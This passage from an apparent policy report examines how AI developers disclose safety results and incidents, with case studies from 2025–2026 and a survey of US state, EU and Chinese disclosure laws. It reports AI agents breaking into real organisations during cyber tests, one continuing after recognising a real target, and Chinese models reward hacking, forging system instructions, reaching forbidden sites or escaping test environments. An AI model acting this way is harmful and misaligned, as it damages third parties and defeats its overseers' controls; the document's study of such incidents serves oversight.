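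Outside testing might even reduce disclosure, since Kartik and colleagues found that one party's information can substitute for another's when publishing is costly. Z.ai, however, disclosed more after outside testing. It published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but after several outsiders published theirs, it reported its own for GLM-5.3. Outside attention may have encouraged this, but Z.ai may also have published because it could present its score on another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, as slightly better than that of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

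A developer is hardest to check when it publishes nothing and keeps its weights private. *A Safety Report*, a comparison of recent models, includes ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, whose weights are not public. On the report's hardest jailbreak test, Doubao gave safe responses only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Doubao's refusals are therefore easy to defeat, but the test doesn't measure whether its answers would help anyone build a weapon. An outside evaluator would need ByteDance's cooperation to find that out.

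## Cases of prompt, late and missing disclosure

A developer that discloses a problem late may have been hiding it or may not have noticed it sooner. The date the developer found out helps distinguish the two, and that date is now public for several cases from 2025 and 2026. These cases suggest that companies disclose a problem faster when someone outside the company has noticed it.

### Models released before their safety reports

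In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without a safety report, although both companies' earlier reports were among the most detailed in the industry. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk.

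OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and never wrote a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and OpenAI later said that it was no more intelligent than o3, which did have a card. The comparison with o3 is a fair reason to skip weapons tests, since o3's results give a rough upper limit on what a weaker model can do, but it is a poor reason to skip tests of behaviour. Anthropic's tests that summer found sycophancy in GPT-4.1 but not in o3.

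xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August, 42 days later. In the meantime, an adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, said on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. In Dye's theory, silence becomes harder to maintain once outsiders know that results exist, and xAI did publish within six weeks. But researchers at rival companies had also criticised xAI in public, which may have mattered more.

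On 17 July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that only three of seven developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. One of its reviewers had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. The institute gave xAI an F for risk assessment, based on evidence from before Grok 4.

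All three companies have since improved. By July 2026, xAI and Google DeepMind had published tests for most or all of the dangers in the institute's index. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers even the cheapest model in the family, so it no longer treats weaker models as exempt. However, a company could still claim an exemption by calling its next model experimental.

### The Hugging Face breach

Anyone can see that a new model has no safety report, but the public may not know when an AI agent has broken into someone else's computers during a test. The table gives the dates for four such break-ins in 2026.

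| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public | Left out at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | Signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May and June |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister on 24 September | Emails and internal dates, which parliament received in November |
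| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic on 30 July | The victims' names and most transcripts |
| A Gemini model broke into three companies | May | Unclear | The press, then Google in September | The whole incident, until the press report |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after it ended, before the company knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, and said the company had hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it concluded that its models were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.

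A day later, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that an unreleased model had taken part in the attack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the incident unprecedented. The disclosure was prompt, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because investigators were already studying the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

The statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity but did not mention that other staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, which the company disclosed in its technical report of 26 August. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool then raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.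 OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew some of the relevant facts about six weeks before the breach. Any rule that requires disclosure within a set time after the developer "knows" about an incident would have to specify whose knowledge counts.

Even the August report may have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went beyond what the August report described, though they saw no sign that it had led to a breach.

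OpenAI's agents also carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. OpenAI therefore could not have disclosed it sooner.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in the same week as the technical report, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents. Hugging Face's announcement would probably have led to investigations whatever OpenAI published, but a detailed report gives investigators more information. Other developers may consider this when they decide how much to disclose.

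### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed. An agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

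OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The public found out 97 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, but it then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. The government took the remaining 14 days, during which officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

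Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

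In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had shared preliminary findings almost at once. It may have acted faster there because the breach was already public, or because it was more urgent. The agents had taken working credentials from Hugging Face, while the Medicare portal held statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. With only two cases, it is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

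The second explanation does not fully excuse the delay. Services Australia checked the portal in September and confirmed that the weakness was real. An attacker could have used it during the weeks when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not. A short early warning would have let the agency repair the portal, even if OpenAI could not yet explain everything its agent had done.

### Four clients of one testing company

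OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face led directly to another disclosure. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after checking 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access during the tests, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

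Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the incidents. By then it had contacted all but one of the victims, whom it was still trying to reach. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had overlooked them for about three months, and it might have overlooked them for longer if OpenAI had said nothing.

The post includes details that embarrass the company. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real, and harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic also lists several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic, and points out that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. The company warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company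 disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Within about a week of Anthropic's post, OpenAI and Meta had also acknowledged incidents in Irregular's tests. When Martin (2026) asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients had the same problem, the company declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Google was another, confirming in September, after a press report, that a Gemini model had broken into real companies during a cyber test. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* dates the break-in to May and calls it the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* lists Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had disclosed incidents in tests overseen by Irregular. Irregular's chief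 executive told Bloomberg that human error was the cause and that the fix was simple.

The sequence looks a little like the unravelling that economists predicted, because each company that spoke made the others' silence more suspicious. It probably happened faster because the companies shared a contractor, Irregular. Once Anthropic had named it, reporters knew which other developers to ask about. A developer that runs all its tests in-house would not face the same pressure.

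The sequence also shows a weakness in outside testing. A company that tests models for several developers may know about incidents at all of them, but it has commercial reasons to keep its clients' problems private. A government institute is freer to disclose them. Martin notes that Britain's AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers during one of the institute's tests.

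### Incidents that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often developers keep incidents secret, because they exclude any incident that stayed secret. This selection problem would matter less if victims reliably noticed incidents, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected Claude's activity. Without Anthropic's review, those incidents would probably still be unknown.

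Victims sometimes notice incidents themselves. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research organisation Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff during another company's test. But Epoch AI studies AI, and an ordinary business might have mistaken the same activity for routine attacks.

A company can also report no incidents because it runs few tests. Anthropic found one incident for every 47,000 runs. A developer that ran a tenth as many tests under the same conditions would expect 0.3 incidents and have a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of none. A developer that never reviewed its runs would also report none, however many incidents it had. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalize those that test the most and review their runs most carefully.

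The selection problem also affects statistics about delays. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against this kind of risk. Half of the disclosures came more than 70 days after the first harmful action. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

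Manifold's list covers incidents up to September 2026 that were public by 30 October. An incident on 1 September is on the list only if someone disclosed it within 59 days, so the list misses recent incidents that took longer to disclose. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than 70 days, even without counting incidents that will never become public.

A method ecologists use to count animals they can't see could give a rough estimate of the hidden incidents. Suppose a developer's own review finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which 4 are on both lists. The outsiders found 4 of the developer's 20, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 26 different incidents, so about 24 remain undiscovered.

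This estimate is probably too low, because serious incidents are easier for both groups to find. The method also requires developers to publish a full list of what they found, which none of these companies has done. But outsiders have found several incidents that OpenAI's staff missed, which suggests that the overlap is small and more incidents remain to be found.

### Reports of misuse

Developers also publish reports on people who try to use their models for harm. OpenAI does so regularly, and on 10 September 2026 Anthropic published its third such report since March 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and "politically motivated individuals".

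In one case, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The project would have altered the virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company said such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

Anthropic also wrote in the report that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It said it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This is consistent with its 2025 decision to release Opus 4 with extra protections, because those protections were mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The admission includes no figures, so it is much less useful than a test result in a system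 card.

The National quotes an unnamed user of X who complained that the report contained "stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly right. Anthropic said it was suspicious of the chikungunya request partly because of the institution named in the application, but it didn't say which institution that was. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic stopped a weapons project or hindered a vaccine laboratory. The company had a reason to leave the name out, since publishing it might have been unfair to innocent scientists.

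Other parts are easier to check. The report includes samples of malicious code, which security companies can compare with attacks they have seen. An independent auditor could examine the biology cases in confidence and confirm that the published account is fair.

Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described. This reveals little about how well its safeguards work, since the company can describe only the operations it noticed. It also chose the most notable cases, so the report doesn't show how common misuse is. A developer could make these reports more informative by publishing how many accounts it investigated, how many it banned, and how long the banned users were active before it caught them.

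The report may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days before the report, one of its researchers had announced that he was resigning over its approach to safety. One case concerned a covert campaign to copy a Claude model's abilities into another model, which harms Anthropic's business whether or not it endangers anyone else. These motives may have influenced which cases Anthropic included, though they don't make the cases false.

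### Chinese developers' accounts of misbehaving agents

No Chinese developer has published an incident report like those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several have described misbehaviour in technical papers, which explain how a company built and trained a model. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed these papers and some related company posts from 2026.

Most of the episodes involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI blamed the same tendency for the Hugging Face breach.

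| Developer | What it has reported | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had denied it access, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down internal systems | Any harm to outsiders |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents looked for answers outside the test environment | Any harm to outsiders |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training | The model's tendency to look for answers outside the test environment |
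| MiniMax | Its models gamed their scores in mathematical proofs and chatbot training | Whether they also tried to leave the test environment |

DeepSeek gave the most detail, and did so without a victim coming forward or a reporter asking. That makes its account more spontaneous than much of what American companies published in 2026. The company has been less open about dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of its V4 model. DeepSeek may see misbehaviour in training as an engineering problem of interest to other researchers, and dangerous capabilities as a political problem.

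Outside testing revealed Moonshot's omission. In August, the American company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in an environment that allowed access to a few websites, including GitHub, and the model immediately went to GitHub. Moonshot may not have seen this behaviour in its own tests, but Colville still counts it as an omission.

Competitors can fill some of the gaps in disclosure. Colville reports that in September Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 model with American and Chinese rivals. Of these, GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment to look for answers. Alibaba stood to benefit from that result, but it also reported that its own model made such attempts. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

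None of the Chinese papers describes an agent that escaped from a properly secured environment or broke into another organisation's systems. Colville notes that no outside evaluator has found evidence of this either. It may never have happened, but the American incidents came to light through victims, reviews of old test records, and the disclosure of a shared contractor's mistake, and Chinese developers may have had none of these.

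Lack of ability is becoming a weaker explanation. Claude entered the three organisations' systems with basic techniques, and by August GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. A Chinese model could therefore probably have done the same if someone had mistakenly connected it to the internet. It is less clear whether the public would hear about it. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and Z.ai has taken down a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found.

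### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also publish promises about what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous, and competition can lead them to change those promises. A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. In earlier versions, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy also introduced the regular risk reports that later revealed the existence of Model 2.

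The new condition makes a pause much less likely. If every developer adopted it, those behind the leader would never have to pause, and the leader would have to only when it was well ahead. In a close race, no developer would have to pause, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that this is also when companies have the strongest incentive to cut safety.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old promise might have achieved little. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the world gets the dangerous models anyway, and the most cautious developer loses its influence over the others. This argument is stronger if the rivals are close behind and unlikely to pause too, and weaker if a pause by a leading company would persuade governments or competitors to act.

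Anthropic's rewrite of its policy may have made honest reporting easier. The old policy could have forced the company to stop work if it found that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards, which gave it a reason not to look too closely. The new policy lets it publish the same finding and continue working, though this also means that each report commits it to less.

The condition also gives Anthropic a new use for other companies' disclosures. To decide whether it has a significant lead, Anthropic needs to know how capable its rivals' best models are, including unreleased ones. This is hard to judge if a rival publishes little, and Anthropic could cite the uncertainty as a reason to continue.

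## What the law requires, permits and discourages in each jurisdiction

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without anyone's approval, but it had to explain the change publicly. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Laws like this now require some of what developers used to disclose voluntarily. The table compares the main ones.

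| Law | Who must report | Which dangers | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | The public gets summaries; officials get incident and internal-use reports | $1 million per violation | No exemption |
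| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Covered if the model operates in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York | Covered if the model operates in Illinois |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Under the code of practice, weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Officials get full reports; the public gets summaries where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covered if they put the model on the EU market |
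| China, generative AI rules | Public services that can influence opinion | Mainly illegal content, discrimination and privacy | Officials | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Covered if they serve users in mainland China |

### What three American states require

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do so in a system card. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, however powerful its model is.

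SB 53 does not specify how much detail a summary needs. A developer could write a paragraph saying that it had run its tests and found the risk acceptable, without giving scores or describing its elicitation methods. The law encourages companies to match the industry's best practice but does not require it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards contain far more than the minimum.

Dye's theory suggests that companies have a reason not to test if they must publish results but don't have to test. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to have and follow a framework that covers how they assess dangerous capabilities. But developers write their own frameworks, and a vague one is easier to follow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles"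 each topic, rather than how it "approaches" each topic, as SB 53 does.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This brings the market slightly closer to the one in Grossman's theory, which assumes sellers can't lie. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it has little effect on a company that publishes almost nothing. A long card contains more claims that could turn out to be wrong, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a short one.

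Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. These descriptions should tell readers more than OpenAI's own redaction policy did. However, a company that writes only a brief summary won't have to describe what it left out, because it has nothing to redact.

California also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. A company that hides a bad result could therefore be reported by the employees who produced it. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, according to Colville.

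New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets out a fine of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement contains no test results, but the list will show which foreign developers accept that the law applies to them.

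### Audits in Illinois

Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

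In Milgrom's theory, someone must be able to verify that nothing is missing. An auditor could partly meet this condition by reading the full internal assessment and checking whether the public summary leaves out the worst results. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company complied with the law, including its own framework, not whether a model is dangerous, so a company that promised few tests could pass easily.

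The Illinois bill also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. If the summaries contain figures, this would make it much easier to compare companies or notice when a test is missing from a newer card.

### Incidents the state laws may miss

The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal show how narrow the reporting rules are. The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

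OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing or injuring anyone, so the breach would probably count only if it fitted the fourth category, and lawyers could argue either way on that. The Medicare breach fits even less well, because the agent was only researching medical spending. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim. It requires the developer to alert an authority within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

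For incidents that qualify, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face breach after reaching its conclusion on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

New York's reporting period can also start earlier, when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A company therefore can't postpone its report simply by continuing to investigate, the kind of reason OpenAI gave for its delay in telling Australia. But the law doesn't settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

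Even a reported incident may not become public, because all three states exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws. The states will publish annual summaries, starting with California in January 2027, but like CAICT's summaries in China, these won't identify the companies involved.

This confidentiality may lead developers to report more, because a developer loses less by telling an official about an embarrassing failure than by telling its customers and rivals. But officials can act on an incident only if the developer notices it and the officials understand what was reported.

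### Which developers fall below the thresholds

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state. Read literally, that wording could include a Chinese open-weight model that a New York company runs on its own servers. Collecting a fine from a developer with no office or assets in America would be harder.

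The computing threshold is a bigger limitation. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, where a token is a short piece of text and active parameters are those the model uses at any one time. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^24, operations, which is only 7% of the American threshold. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also count, but they would have to multiply the total by 14 for the law to cover the model.

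Many Chinese developers try to train models with less computing power because American export controls limit their supply of chips. A company that trains efficiently could therefore release a model with strong cyber skills and have no obligations under California's law. Crowell & Moring say that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but cite a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will probably apply to more foreign companies as training runs grow.

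The revenue threshold creates a second gap. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than $500 million, but a start-up could build an equally capable model and earn less than that. DeepSeek, for example, which Asia Society says has no conventional business model, might exceed the computing threshold and still have to disclose only the basic facts. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might need another law for them.

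### What the penalties add

Fining developers for silence has the same effect as lowering the cost of publishing by the expected fine. In the simple model of disclosure costs, if publishing costs a developer 0.4, the threshold for publishing is 0.8 and only 20% of developers publish. An expected fine of 0.1 for silence lowers the threshold to 0.6, so 40% publish.

For a large company, though, the American penalties are tiny. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, for one violation in California, compared with up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act. Even New York's $3 million fine for repeated violations is less than many companies would lose if a published result drove away one large customer.

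The American fines may still influence behaviour, because a lawsuit from an attorney general would attract publicity and worry business customers. The state can also sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes published promises more believable but ambitious ones riskier. A company could respond by promising less, and the 2026 revisions of several frameworks provide examples.

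### The United States government

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Trump administration has tried to limit what states can require. Its December 2025 executive order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. Neither the order nor the administration's later proposals are statutes (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*), so the three state laws remain in place unless Congress or a court overrides them.

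Federal pressure can still stop a state bill from becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, though Fiefia plans to try again.

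The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline in November that would let stricter state laws survive.

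Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's version would require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. No state law specifically addresses this danger, although the summaries of internal-use risk may mention it. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and may not need his support to pass the bill.

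California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions in their rules on publishing safety results, and all three accept the same system card. They differ mainly in their audits and their deadlines for reporting incidents, and a company can meet all three deadlines by following the shortest. Technology companies argue that they can't follow different rules in every state. This is a reasonable complaint about AI law in general, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by the industry's count, but it is much weaker for the publication of safety results.

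The federal government can also act against a single model without a general AI law, as it did in June 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Any developer deciding how much to publish now has to consider whether the government could use its results to justify a suspension, which could cost far more than California's maximum fine even if it lasted only a few weeks.

Whether such action makes candour riskier depends on where officials get their evidence. If they rely mainly on system cards, the most candid developer is the easiest to suspend, and its rivals will learn to disclose less. If they run their own tests, a developer that discloses nothing is just as exposed to suspension, so publishing adds little risk. CAISI gives the government some ability to run these tests, but it can't test a model kept inside a company unless the company grants access.

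Officials could reduce the problem by being more lenient with companies that disclose promptly. SB 53 doesn't do this, since it bases the size of a fine only on the severity of the violation. The new Democratic majorities have promised to investigate AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. A committee could use a company's published report against it, but it could also demand internal documents from a company that had published nothing, which would make silence less attractive.

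### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The example model with 40 billion active parameters would fall just below the EU threshold.

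These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless they pose a systemic risk. A Chinese developer whose model exceeds the limit therefore has the same duties as OpenAI, even if it releases the weights openly.

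The act gives little detail about what a good risk assessment contains. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show the regulator that they comply with the act, while others must show it in some other way.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list. This is close to the pattern in published tests, except that Mistral signed.

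Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a full account of their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The model report has to explain the company's tests, results and safeguards, and is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. According to a passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it also has to describe how the company uses the model in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office could therefore learn more than the public does about how far AI is speeding up a company's research.

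The code requires much less disclosure to the public than to European officials. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove commercially sensitive material and skip the summary for a model that is as safe as one it has already covered. A company could therefore give European officials hundreds of pages, publish almost nothing, and still comply fully with the code. This may explain how Mistral could sign the code and still get an F for risk assessment.

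The code's incident rules are broader than the American ones. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would fit this rule better than California's. These reports also go to officials.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models directly or through experts, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose the fines in the table. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

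Under the European system, a company risks fairly little by being honest with officials, who must protect trade secrets, and refusing is expensive. The system does less to encourage publication. A developer might publish less if it can tell customers that European regulators have already seen everything. But a company that has written a full model report has already done most of the work of publishing one, and the AI Office knows that the tests exist. The Commission could therefore pressure silent companies by announcing which ones have submitted reports.

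### What Chinese developers file before release

China regulates AI developers heavily, but mostly for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The government publishes the names of approved services but not their test results.

A technical standard sets out the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company also tests whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer. These tests don't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon or write an exploit.

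Asia Society's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They said officials give little attention to weapons, and companies give almost none to loss of control. Developers treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. Some argued that American limits on chips make the problem worse, because a company short of computing power will use less of it for testing. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, but they probably do face that choice.

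The filing system therefore offers a mundane explanation for the lack of published tests of dangerous capabilities. Chinese companies spend their testing budgets on what the law requires, and the law doesn't require tests of biological or cyber capabilities. Because of the filing system, nearly every major Chinese developer also holds unpublished safety results of some kind. Publishing these results would reveal little about severe dangers, but it would show how the companies test and how often their models fail.

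China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies first issued in September 2024, covers more serious risks. The 2025 version discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without being fined, and it doesn't require anyone to publish test results. It does make publishing results on these topics somewhat less politically risky for a company, because the state has already said that they matter.

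### Incidents, software flaws and Z.ai's ledger

China requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents faster than any American or European rule does. Since November 2025, most companies have had four hours to tell the authorities about a serious incident. Colville notes that they have no duty to tell the public. American federal law imposes no general duty to tell the public either, but victims there can speak publicly, as Hugging Face did. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be a less reliable source, because the same reporting system covers victims and developers.

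China's 2021 rules also restrict disclosure of software flaws. A researcher generally may not publish a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, which resembles good practice elsewhere, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Researchers also may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the maker. If a Chinese model found a new flaw in Chrome, its developer could tell Google but not CAISI. This makes it harder for a developer to prove to foreign evaluators that its model can find such flaws.

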